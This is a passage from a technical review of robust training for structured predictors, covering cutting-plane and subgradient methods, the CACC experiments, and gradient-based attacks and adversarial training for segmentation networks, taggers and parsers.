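The actual number of rounds is often far below the bound. In the two-word example, R² is 2, so for ε = 0.1 the bound allows 640 rounds, but the algorithm needed only two constraints. Joachims and colleagues report that the working set usually held fewer than a few hundred constraints, even for problems with hundreds of thousands of examples. But they also construct a problem with infinitely many classes where, after k constraints, every unused class still violates its constraint by 1/(k+1), so the number of rounds grows with 1/ε.

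The search doesn't have to be exact in every round. Adding any constraint violated by more than ε raises the lower bound by at least ε²/(8R²), so the learner adds such constraints for at most 8R²CΔ̄/ε² rounds. It can therefore use a fast search and run the exact search only when the fast one finds no such constraint. Joachims and colleagues also save time on the quadratic programs by starting each one from the previous solution and solving the early ones only roughly.

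Generating constraints as needed also produces a smaller model than listing every changed input in advance. For handwritten digits, Teo and colleagues compared their cutting-plane method with an SVM trained on all the transformed copies of each image. Both made significantly fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, but the cutting-plane model needed about half as many support vectors (the training items that determine the solution) as the SVM trained on all the copies.

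### The subgradient method

A simpler method follows the slope of the objective and doesn't need a quadratic program. Where the robust loss has a kink, it uses a subgradient. The worst pair (x̃\*, y\*) at weights w gives one directly:

$$g=\varphi(\tilde x^*,y^*)-\varphi(\tilde x^*,\hat y)$$

To see why, consider other weights w′. The adversary could still choose the same pair, although it may now have a better one. The loss at w′ is therefore at least the value of the old pair:

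$$\ell_{\mathcal S}(w')\;\ge\;w'\cdot g+\Delta(y^*,\hat y)\;=\;\ell_{\mathcal S}(w)+g\cdot(w'-w)$$

The right side is linear in w′, equals the loss at w, and is no greater than the loss at any other weights, so g is a subgradient. Training doesn't require knowing how x̃\* would change with the weights, and the features can depend on the input in any way.

At step s, the learner picks a training example, finds its worst pair, and updates the weights:

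$$w\;\leftarrow\;\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)w-\frac{C}{s}\,g$$

The first term comes from the penalty on the weights. If some weights must be non-negative, the learner sets any of those that are negative to zero after the update. Each step requires one search and an update of the weights that g affects, and the method stores only the current weights. A cutting-plane round requires n searches and solving a quadratic program.

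Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, tested this approach on handwritten words, without an adversary. Ten rounds of training on 600 words and testing on 5,500 together took 17 seconds. The linear model's average error was 0.20, statistically equivalent to a previously published result. They advise choosing the step sizes in advance, because searching for the best step each time can leave the method stuck at a kink in the objective that isn't the minimum.

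The main drawback is that the method has no natural stopping point. In the two-word example, it moves from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and then to the optimal weights (1, 1). The loss there is zero, so only the penalty affects the next step, which shrinks the weights to (⅔, ⅔). Later steps lead to (½, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The moves get smaller, but nothing in the calculation shows how close the weights are to the optimum. Teo and colleagues guarantee that the average objective over T steps, measured at each step on the example used in that step, exceeds the best attainable average by at most an amount proportional to R²C log T / T. Ratliff and colleagues show that with a constant step size, the weights approach the optimum quickly at first but may stay some distance from it.

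### Frank-Wolfe and saddle-point methods

The block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe method of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also handles one example at a time, but it calculates its step size and can measure its remaining error. It writes the weights as a sum of contributions v_t, one per example, and stores a matching share b_t of the distances. Both start at zero. After finding the worst pair for example t, with subgradient g_t and distance Δ_t, it moves that example's contribution towards −(C/n)g_t and its share towards (C/n)Δ_t. The best fraction of the way to move is

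$$\gamma=\frac{w\cdot\big(v_t+\tfrac Cn g_t\big)+\tfrac Cn\Delta_t-b_t}{\big\|v_t+\tfrac Cn g_t\big\|^2}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. In the two-word example, the first fraction is ½, which leads to (0, 1) instead of (0, 2). Adding up the numerators for all examples gives an upper bound on how far the objective is from its optimum.

The formula requires a linear score, the penalty ½‖w‖² and unrestricted weights, so an AMN with non-negative link weights needs a modified version. The bound on the remaining error also requires an exact search. The method must store a contribution for every example. Working one example at a time has no advantage when the training data are one large network, because that network is the only example.

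Saddle-point methods treat training as a game between the weights and the adversary's variables, and update both in each round. If each update uses only the gradient at the current point, the variables can circle the solution without reaching it. The extragradient method of Taskar and colleagues avoids this by taking a trial step, computing the gradients there, and using them to update from the original point.

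This method requires the adversary's problem to be a linear program or a similar convex relaxation, so it can't help with a model that has neither. It is useful when such a program exists but is too large for a quadratic solver. CACC's program has the right form, but after every step the method has to move the adversary's variables to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Joachims and colleagues note that Taskar's version needs a special network-flow solver for this step. CACC's budget makes the step even harder because it links the changes on all the pages.

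### When the search misses the worst pair

All these methods have to search for the worst pair, and that search is often intractable. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, distinguish two kinds of approximation. Undergenerating searches, such as greedy search, consider only some of the valid options. Overgenerating searches, such as linear relaxations, consider all the valid options and some invalid ones.

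One undergenerating search alternates between finding the best output for the current input and finding the best input for that output. It can stop early even when it has already found an attack that raises the loss. Suppose pages A and B are both spam and each has one word. A's word has weight ½ for spam, and B's has weight 12. B also links to ten more spam pages that have no words, and each link adds 2 to the score if the two pages it joins have the same label, whether spam or not. The adversary may delete one word. The table gives the value of the bracket in the hinge loss for the two labellings that matter.

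| Change | Only A wrong | All 12 pages wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delete A's word | 1 | 0 |
| Delete B's word | 0.5 | 11.5 |

On the original input, the worst labelling has only A wrong. The best change for that labelling is to delete A's word, which raises the value to 1. The worst labelling for the new input still has only A wrong, so the search stops at 1, although the true robust loss is 11.5. To reach 11.5, the search would have to delete B's word and make B's group wrong at the same time, because neither change raises the value on its own. Restarting the search from each possible deletion would solve this small case, but a large network has too many starting points.

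A cutting-plane algorithm that uses this search can stop with ξ = 1 when the true loss is 11.5. Finley and Joachims prove that training with an undergenerating search always ends after a polynomial number of constraints, however bad the search is, so finishing training is no evidence that the model is robust.

The same failure occurred in tests without an adversary, where a model that linked every pair of labels had to give each item several labels. Loopy belief propagation often missed violated constraints, so training stopped too soon. On Reuters news articles, the resulting model got 15.80% of the labels wrong, no better than predicting the same labels for every article. With the same method of exact inference for prediction, a model trained with a linear relaxation got 6.38% wrong, and one trained with an exact search got 5.59% wrong.

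An undergenerating search can still give a guarantee if its value is always at least a known fraction ρ of the maximum. But, as with the rounding guarantee for three or more labels, the fraction applies to scores, not to the differences that make up the loss. If the true output scores 100 and the maximum is 111, a search with ρ = 0.9 can return a value of 99.9 and miss the loss of 11. An adversary complicates this further because the true output's score then changes with the input. Ratliff and colleagues have a similar result for subgradient training, but they acknowledge that an approximate search doesn't produce the kind of subgradient the result requires.

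In practice, a slightly inexact search may do little harm to ordinary accuracy. Finley and Joachims built an artificial search with a known ρ and compared it with exact training. At ρ = 0.9, the error on four real datasets stayed within one percentage point of the exact result, but on a synthetic dataset it rose from 6.86% to 13.19%. These tests used unchanged inputs, so they don't show how a missed attack would affect a robust model. There is good reason to expect more damage in that case, because an adversary looks for the cases that training missed.

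### Why a relaxation is safer

An overgenerating search makes the opposite error: it includes fractional attacks as well as every real one. If it finds no violation above ε, no real attack has one either, so the final ξ + ε is a valid upper bound on the robust loss. The iteration bound still applies, with R measured over the fractional attacks too. However, as with CACC under a hard budget, the weights may not be the best available.

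Training with the relaxation can reduce this problem. On one dataset in Finley and Joachims' tests, the relaxation left 84% of labels fractional for a model trained with exact search, but only 0.4% for a model trained with the relaxation. This training penalizes fractional labels, so it favors weights that produce fewer of them. The same may happen with an adversary, but a hard budget on the adversary's changes limits the benefit, because the relaxed loss is zero only for a model that withstands any number of changes.

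A learner can combine both kinds of search. It first runs a fast undergenerating search, adding the real attacks it finds as constraints until the search finds no more. It then uses the relaxation to check the weights, and if this reveals a larger violation, it adds the fractional attack as another constraint.

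## What did experiments with the convex methods find?

The experiments with CACC used networks small enough for a general-purpose solver to solve the whole training program, so they didn't need the large-scale methods. Torkamani compared CACC with its three special cases: a linear SVM, SVMInvar (which models the adversary but ignores the links) and an ordinary AMN.

| Dataset | Objects | Words | Links | Training and testing |
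| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 10 graphs of 100 nodes, two classes | 30 | About eight neighbours per node, seven from its own class | Ten-fold cross-validation |
| Political blogs | Liberal and conservative blogs, from a 2004 collection of 1,490 | 100 | Hyperlinks from 2004 | Tuned on text from February 2012, trained on early May, tested on late May |
| Reuters | News articles on four topics, in seven time periods | 200 | Two most similar articles | Trained on one period and tested on the next |

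In the synthetic graphs, ten words indicate the positive class, ten indicate the negative class and ten are neutral. Half of the nodes have, on average, two words for their own class, one for the other class and three neutral words. The other half have one word for each class and three neutral words, so only their links indicate their class.

Torkamani added new text to the old blog data. Many of the original blogs had disappeared by 2012, and he removed those that had become empty or spam pages. He chose the 100 words that best predicted a blog's politics, without using the text from late May. The Reuters periods contain 300 to 400 articles each, according to Lowd's *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*.

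The simulated attacker knew each model's weights and solved CACC's linear program for the adversary to find the most damaging word changes. Its budget at test time ranged from 0 to 25% of "the total number of features present in the data". Torkamani also attacked the validation data, with a budget of 0, 10 or 20%, and used the results to choose each method's settings. These were the constant C for all four methods, plus the training budget D for CACC and SVMInvar.

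### Error rates under attack

Torkamani plots the error rates and gives few numbers in the text, so the findings are mostly about which method did better. CACC had the lowest error at almost every point when the attacker was active, even when the settings were chosen on clean data. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as the AMN. Preparing it for a 20% attacker raised its error on clean data by less than one percentage point on the synthetic graphs and Reuters articles, and not at all on the blogs.

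CACC also did slightly better than the AMN on unattacked blogs. Torkamani suggests this is because the blogs' topics change over time. That may be right, but the training and test texts were only a few weeks apart.

The AMN did better than SVMInvar against weak attacks and worse against strong ones. On the blogs, its error jumped at a certain attack budget and rose above that of the plain SVM. Torkamani traced the jump to one or two of the eight cross-validation folds, where so many blogs had the wrong label that the errors spread to others through the links. If the error in one fold rises from 10% to 90%, the average over eight folds rises by only ten percentage points, so the average understates the failure on the affected network. The synthetic graphs and Reuters showed a smoother version of the same effect.

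Random changes did little harm to any of the methods. The reason can be seen in the synthetic graphs, each of which has about 550 words across 3,000 possible node-word entries. More than four in five random switches therefore add a word. A third of the added words are neutral, and the rest are about as likely to support the true class as the wrong one. A model's accuracy under random noise is thus a poor guide to its accuracy against an informed attacker. Torkamani tested only random changes and an attacker who knows the model's weights, not one who has to estimate them from its predictions.

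### Robust training caps the largest weights

Torkamani also compared the weights that the AMN and CACC learned for the blogs. The AMN gave a few words very large weights, which he considers one of the main reasons for its vulnerability. CACC's weights covered a much narrower range, and he notes in his thesis that many of them were at the maximum.

The CACC program explains this pattern. With two labels, the optimal weight of any word the adversary can switch is at most μ, the penalty per change, which the solver sets along with the weights. The published papers do not derive this cap, but the argument is short. It starts with a word that has weight w for spam.

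- **On a spam page that contains the word,** the adversary can keep it, which counts w against a wrong label, or delete it at a price of μ. The word therefore protects the page by w or μ, whichever is smaller.
- **On a legitimate page without the word,** adding it gains the adversary w − μ if w is greater than μ, and nothing otherwise.
- **On a legitimate page that already contains the word,** a larger w only makes the wrong label more attractive.

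Raising w above μ therefore never lowers the loss but always increases the penalty on the weights. CACC does not cap the link weights in this way, because its adversary cannot change links.

The comparison of weights doesn't establish how much of CACC's robustness comes from the cap. A direct test would be to train an ordinary AMN with a limit on its largest word weight and attack it in the same way. If that AMN did as well as CACC, there would be little reason to use the larger program. Torkamani and Lowd later trained a model with a penalty on its largest weight, but they tested it on data that had changed over time, without an attacker.

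### How severe the simulated attack was

The test attacker solved the same linear program that CACC trains against. CACC was therefore the only method that used both the links and the right model of the attack, so its lead is partly due to the test's design. The test is still useful for checking whether robustness on the training network carries over to a new one. It doesn't show how well CACC would perform against an attacker with a different goal or different powers.

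The attacker also maximised the hinge loss instead of the number of errors, which may have favoured CACC. Suppose that eleven unlinked spam pages each contain two spam words and one legitimate word, from a vocabulary of ten words of each kind, all with a weight of 0.1. On each page, the true label scores only 0.1 higher than the wrong one, well short of the required margin of 1, so every harmful switch adds 0.1 to the loss, whichever page it is on. With 22 switches, the attacker could flip the predictions for all eleven pages by making two switches on each, or for only two pages by making eleven on each. Both attacks add 2.2 to the loss, so they are equally good under the linear program's objective.

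Ties like this are more likely when many words have the same weight, as they do in CACC. If one word has a much larger weight than the others, as in the AMN, the attacker can switch it only once per page and then has to move on to other pages. The simulated attack may therefore have come closer to the worst case for the AMN than for CACC. Torkamani does not say how the solver chose between equally good attacks.

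A rough calculation for the synthetic graphs also suggests that the attack fell short of the worst case, or that CACC's error was high. Half of the nodes, 50 in all, have on average one more word for their own class than for the other, and the rest have no such advantage. If an attacker deletes one own-class word from each of these 50 nodes, the words no longer indicate, on average, which class a node belongs to. The links still show which nodes belong together, but not which group is positive, so any of the four models should do about as well as guessing, with an error near 50%.

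Those 50 deletions are about 9% of the 550 words in a graph. The largest test budget was 25%, which is about 137 switches if it is a share of the words that occur, or 750 if it is a share of all possible entries. Torkamani writes that CACC is "still robust against adversaries of any strength". That can be true of the attacks he simulated, but not of the worst attacks within the same budgets.

In all three datasets, CACC could also use links that the attacker could not change. In the synthetic graphs, seven of every eight links join nodes of the same class, so moving weight from words to links is a good defence. On Reuters the protection is partly artificial, because the links are based on the similarity of the articles' text. Rewriting an article would probably change its links too, but the simulated attack left them unchanged.

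None of the datasets contains a real adversary. Political bloggers rarely hide their views, and a news agency has no reason to disguise an article about grain. The networks are also small. Torkamani left web spam, his motivating example, for future work, and expected CACC to need changes to handle numeric attributes and partly labelled data. Lowd later listed spam on YouTube, SoundCloud and the social network Tagged.com as ongoing work, with millions of objects to label. He also listed how best to validate adversarial models outside industry as an open question.

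### Eleven years of political blogs

In their 2014 experiment, Torkamani and Lowd tested the weight penalty on the same collection of blogs. This time they took each blog's text from the Internet Archive snapshot closest to 10 October in every year from 2003 to 2013. They left out blogs with no activity in the four months before and after that date. The task was again to label each blog as liberal or conservative from its words and links.

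They split the blogs into three separate networks, trained on one, tuned the settings on the second and tested on the third, then rotated the roles. For each training network, they selected the 250 most informative words. They trained and tuned only on text from 2004 but tested on all eleven years. The robust model added the penalty on the largest weight to an ordinary structural SVM, with the same strength for words and links.

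In 2004 the two models had very similar error rates. Both did worse in earlier and later years, but the robust model's error was often substantially lower. Torkamani's thesis shows the yearly errors only in a plot, with an axis from 10% to 40%. He attributes the robust model's advantage to the penalty keeping it from relying too much on a few words, such as a political buzzword that later goes out of fashion.

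This explanation is plausible. The settings were chosen on 2004 data, so the robust model's advantage in later years could not have come from tuning to those years. But the two models performed about equally in 2004, so the tuning data may have provided little basis for choosing a strong penalty over a weak one. Another set of 2004 blogs might have led to a weaker penalty and a smaller benefit in other years.

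The experiment also doesn't compare the penalty with other ways of keeping the weights small. A stronger squared penalty would reduce large weights too, and might have helped in the years when the vocabulary changed. Torkamani and Lowd stopped both models after 50 rounds of cutting-plane training and kept the weights from whichever round did best on the tuning data. Those weights may not minimise either model's training objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

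The eleven test years are also weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be, because the same three pairs of trained models produced all the results. A model that happened to rely on durable words would look good every year. The set of blogs changed as some became inactive, but the political labels dated from 2004. The links also appear to have stayed the same, since the new crawls collected only text. If so, the experiment tested the limit on link weights without any change to the links.

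The larger problem is that nobody was trying to mislead the model. New topics change many blogs at once, and those changes don't depend on the model's weights. An attacker would change the words with the largest weights. The result supports the penalty as protection against changing vocabulary, but it isn't direct evidence about attacks.

### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. Torkamani offered the CACC code and datasets on request, and his thesis mentions a plan to release the yearly blog data and the robust SVM code. In 2019, six years after CACC, Wang and Gong still described collective classification in adversarial settings as "largely unexplored".

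Zhou and Vorobeychik's link attacks are the closest later comparison. They also made the ordinary AMN perform worse than the SVM, but they do not test CACC's advantage against changes to words.

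## How are neural structured predictors trained against worst-case inputs?

All the training methods so far rely on a score that is linear in the weights. Most current taggers, parsers and segmentation systems compute their scores with neural networks, which makes the training loss non-convex. For example, suppose a network has two weights in series, and the true label outscores the wrong one by θ₁θ₂. The hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − θ₁θ₂), which is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training may therefore stop at weights that are only locally best, with no way to tell from the calculation whether better ones exist.

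The adversary's problem also gets harder, because the effect of one change to the input now depends on all the others. But networks offer the adversary something in return. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slope of the loss for each weight, also computes it for each entry of the input. If the inputs are numbers, such as pixel values, the adversary can follow that slope uphill. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

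$$\tilde x\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big[\,\tilde x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\tilde x}L(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π moves every entry back to within ε of its original value and into the valid range. Only the sign of the slope matters because each entry has its own limit, so a linear function increases most when every entry moves as far as allowed. A typical limit for images is ε = 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

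### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the inputs and updating the weights. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, use this version for image segmentation:

1. Take a batch of training images and split it in two.
2. Leave the first part unchanged. Start each image in the second part at a random point within the limit and take T attack steps against the current weights.
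3. Add the losses on the two parts, treat the changed images as fixed, and take one gradient step on the weights.

Attacking every image with T attack steps multiplies the computation for training by about T + 1, since each attack step takes roughly as much computation as a weight update.

The third step resembles the subgradient method for linear models, but PGD may stop at a poor local maximum. Because PGD is an undergenerating search, a low loss at the end of training may only mean that the attack was weak.

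### One change for a hundred thousand labels

A typical segmentation network computes a score for each possible class at each pixel and gives the pixel the class with the highest score. No link terms join the labels, so the network chooses each one separately and doesn't need to search over labellings. The labels depend on one another only through the layers that compute the scores. The adversary still faces a joint problem, because it has one image to change, every change affects the scores of many pixels, and it tries to make 100,000 or more labels wrong at once.

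The standard cross-entropy loss is a poor objective for an attack that tries to make as many pixels wrong as possible. The attack maximises the sum of −log p over all pixels, where p is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's true class. With two classes, the slope of a pixel's loss with respect to its two scores is ±(1 − p). A pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99 in the attack's next step, while one that is still right, with p = 0.9, has a weight of 0.1. The pixels that are already wrong therefore influence the step most, although raising their loss adds no errors. Attacks on AMNs had the same mismatch between loss and error count.

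Gu and colleagues correct for this in an attack they call SegPGD. At step t of T, it maximises

$$(1-\lambda_t)\sum_{\text{right pixels}}L_a\;+\;\lambda_t\sum_{\text{wrong pixels}}L_a,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where L_a is the loss on pixel a. The first step ignores pixels that are already wrong, and by the last step they have nearly the same weight as the others. Ignoring them throughout doesn't work well, because later changes to the image can make some of them right again. Two other schedules that rise from 0 to nearly ½ were about equally effective.

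Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that a pixel's weight in SegPGD jumps whenever its predicted label flips, which makes the attack's direction unstable. Their attack multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. In the two-class example, this factor is 0.99 for the pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.01 for the one with p = 0.01, and it changes smoothly in between. The attack also works on tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames.

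On one ordinarily trained network, 100 steps of PGD reduced the mean intersection over union (mIoU) to 6.79%, while SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%. The mIoU is the average over classes of the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class divided by the number that either belong to it or were assigned to it.

### How stronger attacks lowered earlier claims

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) found the opposite ranking of the two attacks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, they ran both for 300 steps on six models at three attack sizes each, and SegPGD left fewer pixels correct than CosPGD in all 18 cases. The two groups used different models and optimisers, so the best way of weighting the pixels seems to depend on the set-up. A defender who tests with only one attack can easily overestimate a model's robustness.

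Croce and colleagues therefore combine three attacks. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. It has an upper limit, and its slope goes to zero as a pixel becomes completely wrong, so such pixels automatically stop influencing the attack. The second uses cross-entropy but masks every pixel that is currently wrong. The third does the same but also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its true class, to attack the mIoU. The mIoU depends on all the test images together, so it can't be attacked one image at a time, but it is never higher than the average accuracy per class, which is a sum over images and so can be.

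They also found that attacks often got stuck, and that starting with a larger limit on the size of the change helped. Each attack spends 90 steps at twice the allowed size, 90 at one and a half times, and the last 120 at the allowed size. Their test, SEA, then keeps the most damaging result from the three attacks for each image. Finding the combination of results across images that lowers the mIoU most is hard, so they search greedily.

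These attacks overturned the results for DDC-AT, the first attempt to train segmentation networks adversarially. The table gives its mIoU on PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes and a background class, for input changes of up to 8/255. Gu and colleagues measured the values for PGD, and Croce and colleagues measured the last two.

| Attack | mIoU of DDC-AT (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.9 |
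| PGD, 10 steps | 28.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 19.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5 |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3 |
| SEA | 0.0 |

Even at a quarter of this attack size, SEA left only 0.2% of the pixels correct. An attack may not find the most damaging change, so each number in the table is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, including the figures for newer models that still look robust under SEA. Croce and colleagues note that SEA relies entirely on gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that makes gradients uninformative.

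### What better attacks and better starting points gain

A stronger attack can also improve training. Gu and colleagues trained the same network with PGD and with SegPGD, then tested both versions with 100 steps of PGD. On VOC, training with SegPGD instead of PGD raised the mIoU from 13.9% to 14.5% with three attack steps per update, and from 17.0% to 19.2% with seven. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, it raised the mIoU from 4.0% to 13.0% with three steps but only from 22.8% to 23.1% with seven. Taking more steps usually helped more than reweighting the pixels, as SegPGD does. Against an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change, the PGD-trained networks did slightly better on VOC.

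Croce and colleagues found no benefit from training with their own losses and kept ordinary cross-entropy. They expected this for the Jensen–Shannon loss, because it gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels, which helps the attack but hurts training, since training has to correct those pixels. SegPGD training avoids this conflict by using the reweighted loss only to find the changed image, and ordinary cross-entropy to update the model's weights.

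The larger gain came from the initial weights. Segmentation networks usually start from a network trained to classify whole images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Croce and colleagues instead started from an ImageNet classifier that had already been adversarially trained, and randomly initialised only the final part of the network, which produces the labels. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly on VOC for one network design, with SEA as the attack. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

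| Initial weights | Attack steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

With five steps, models starting from ordinary weights took 300 epochs to become as robust as models starting from robust weights were after 50. On this dataset, the robust start therefore mainly saved computation. This saving doesn't count the computation used to train the robust classifier, but such classifiers are freely available. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the robust start also gave a better result. After 32 epochs, 56.2% of pixels were correct at 4/255, compared with 52.2% after 128 epochs from ordinary weights.

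Pixel accuracy overstates how well these models perform, because classes that cover large areas dominate it. The model in the fifth row of the table labels 71.7% of pixels correctly at 8/255, but its mIoU is 34.6%. On ADE20K, the best-trained version of the same design had an mIoU of 31.7% without an attack, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that earlier attacks ignore how the labels in an image relate to one another. Their attack starts with the pixels where the network is least confident and spreads to more confident ones. They report that it does more damage than existing attacks and that training with it makes networks more robust.

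Another approach changes the training images without using an adversary. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports tests on networks trained with images whose segments had been repainted in other styles. Under attack, one family of networks kept about 80% of its normal accuracy, almost regardless of the attack's strength. The attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and Gu and colleagues consider single steps too weak to fool segmentation networks effectively. If the gradients are informative, accuracy should eventually fall to zero as the allowed change grows, and Croce and colleagues checked that it did under their attacks. Accuracy that levels off at about 80% of normal suggests that the attack stopped working, so SEA might give a very different result.

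### Taggers: perturbing the word vectors

Words are discrete, with nothing between "bank" and "river", so an adversary has no slope to follow when changing them. But neural taggers first turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an adversary can shift those numbers slightly. *SeqVAT* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) applies this to taggers that end in a conditional random field (CRF). A CRF adds a score for each pair of neighbouring labels and turns the total scores into probabilities for whole label sequences. These taggers therefore choose their labels jointly, unlike the segmentation networks.

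SeqVAT builds on virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, designed to work without labels. The adversary looks for the small change r that moves the model's predictions furthest from its own predictions on the original input, and training penalises that movement:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\delta}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,P(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,P(y\mid x+r)\,\big]$$

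KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Because the true labels don't appear, the learner can also use unlabelled sentences. Finding r takes a little more care than in PGD because the divergence has its minimum at r = 0, where its slope is zero. The method therefore uses the curvature, which it estimates from a gradient taken a small step away.

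For a tagger, the simplest version compares the predictions before and after the input change word by word, but this can miss a complete change of output. Suppose the tagger initially predicts the labels AA or BB for a two-word sentence, with probability ½ each, and after the change it predicts AB or BA with probability ½ each. Each word is still equally likely to be A or B, so the word-by-word divergence is zero, even though every sequence that was possible before is now impossible.

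Comparing all the label sequences takes too much computation, since a 20-word sentence with nine possible labels per word has about 10^19 of them. SeqVAT finds the k most probable sequences for the original sentence and puts all the others into one group. It then computes the divergence between two lists of k + 1 probabilities. Grouping outcomes cannot increase the divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full one. Chen and colleagues used k = 3 for news text and k = 9 for spoken commands. No single k was best for every dataset.

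The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of true items that the model finds. The tasks are finding names and splitting sentences into phrases.

| Training | Names (CoNLL 2003) | Phrases (CoNLL 2000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.20 | 95.18 |
| Adversarial, using the labels | 91.63 | 95.30 |
| Virtual adversarial, word by word | 91.55 | 95.21 |
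| SeqVAT | 91.76 | 95.45 |
| SeqVAT with extra unlabelled text | 92.27 | 96.34 |

All these scores are for unchanged sentences. They show that the penalty helps the tagger generalise, but Chen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. The perturbations are also probably too small to protect against word changes. At the start of each epoch, the method rescales the word embeddings so that their 300 entries have a variance of 1, which gives a typical embedding a length of about √300 ≈ 17. The total change to a sentence's word embeddings is limited to 0.4, so the adversary can move one word's embedding by at most about 2% of its length, which isn't enough to turn it into another word. Without the rescaling, the model could make the perturbation irrelevant by learning very long embeddings. *Enhance Robustness of Sequence Labelling with Masked Adversarial Training* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,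 also 2020) reports gains in robustness as well as accuracy from a related method.

### When a changed word changes the right answer

An adversary that replaces actual words may change the correct parse, but robust training requires the true output to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the last phrase describes the eating. If "a fork" becomes "an olive", the phrase describes the pizza, although the parts of speech are the same. The correct tree has changed, so training the parser to keep the old one would teach it an error.

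Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, use two other parsers, B and C, as judges of the parser under attack, A. Let f measure how far two trees agree. The attack looks for a sentence x̃ with a high value of

$$-f(A,B)-f(A,C)+f(B,C)$$

where each letter stands for that parser's tree for x̃. The value is high when the judges agree with each other but not with A. (The paper describes f as a measure of difference, but the signs are only right if it measures agreement.) A neural generator rewrites the whole sentence, and Han and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning to raise this value. It also earns a reward for fluent sentences and for staying close to the original meaning. It can change the length of a sentence, and once trained, it needs no further access to parser A.

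The judges make mistakes too, so Han and colleagues also asked people with linguistic training to check 50 generated sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which the attacked model makes at least one error. The simpler attack takes one gradient step in the embeddings, then picks the nearest words.

| Task and attack | According to the two judges | According to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
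| Parsing, original sentences | 40.7 | – |
| Parsing, one-step word replacement | 67.4 | 64 |
| Parsing, generated sentences | 89.0 | 72 |
| Tagging, original sentences | 45.7 | – |
| Tagging, one-step word replacement | 71.6 | 16 |
| Tagging, generated sentences | 89.0 | 52 |

Using the judges to measure errors overstates the attacks' success, especially in tagging. By this measure, the one-step attack caused errors in 71.6% of sentences, but people found errors in only 16%. In many of the sentences the judges marked as errors, both reference taggers were probably wrong and the tagger under attack was right. The parser also disagreed with the judges on 40.7% of ordinary sentences (first row), which means that much of the 89.0% is not due to the attack. People rated the fluency of the generated parsing sentences 3.84 out of 5, compared with 4.64 for the originals.

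To defend the parser, Han and colleagues added 2,000 generated sentences to its training data, with the judges' trees as the correct answers. The share of words attached correctly in ordinary test sentences rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding 2,000 ordinary sentences on which the judges agreed gave 95.51%, so 0.08 of the 0.21-point gain came from having more data. Tagging accuracy rose from 97.55% to 97.68% with 1,000 generated sentences.

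Retraining hardly changed robustness. By human judgement, the parser made errors in 72% of the attacked sentences before retraining and 70% after, a difference of one sentence out of 50. Han and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ for this difference, from a test on repeated resamples of the 50 sentences. A one-sentence difference can't support such a value, because resampling the same sentences doesn't add evidence. The word-level error rate fell from 18.3% to 17.0%. The parser was also retrained only once, while PGD training computes new attacks against each new set of weights.

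### Graph networks: a bound instead of an attack

Training against attacks doesn't rule out a stronger attack. Graph networks can instead be trained on a bound obtained by relaxing the adversary's problem, an approach that resembles CACC. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) does this for nodes with binary attributes, such as whether a page contains a given word. The adversary may switch at most q attributes on each node and at most Q in total, but it can't change links.

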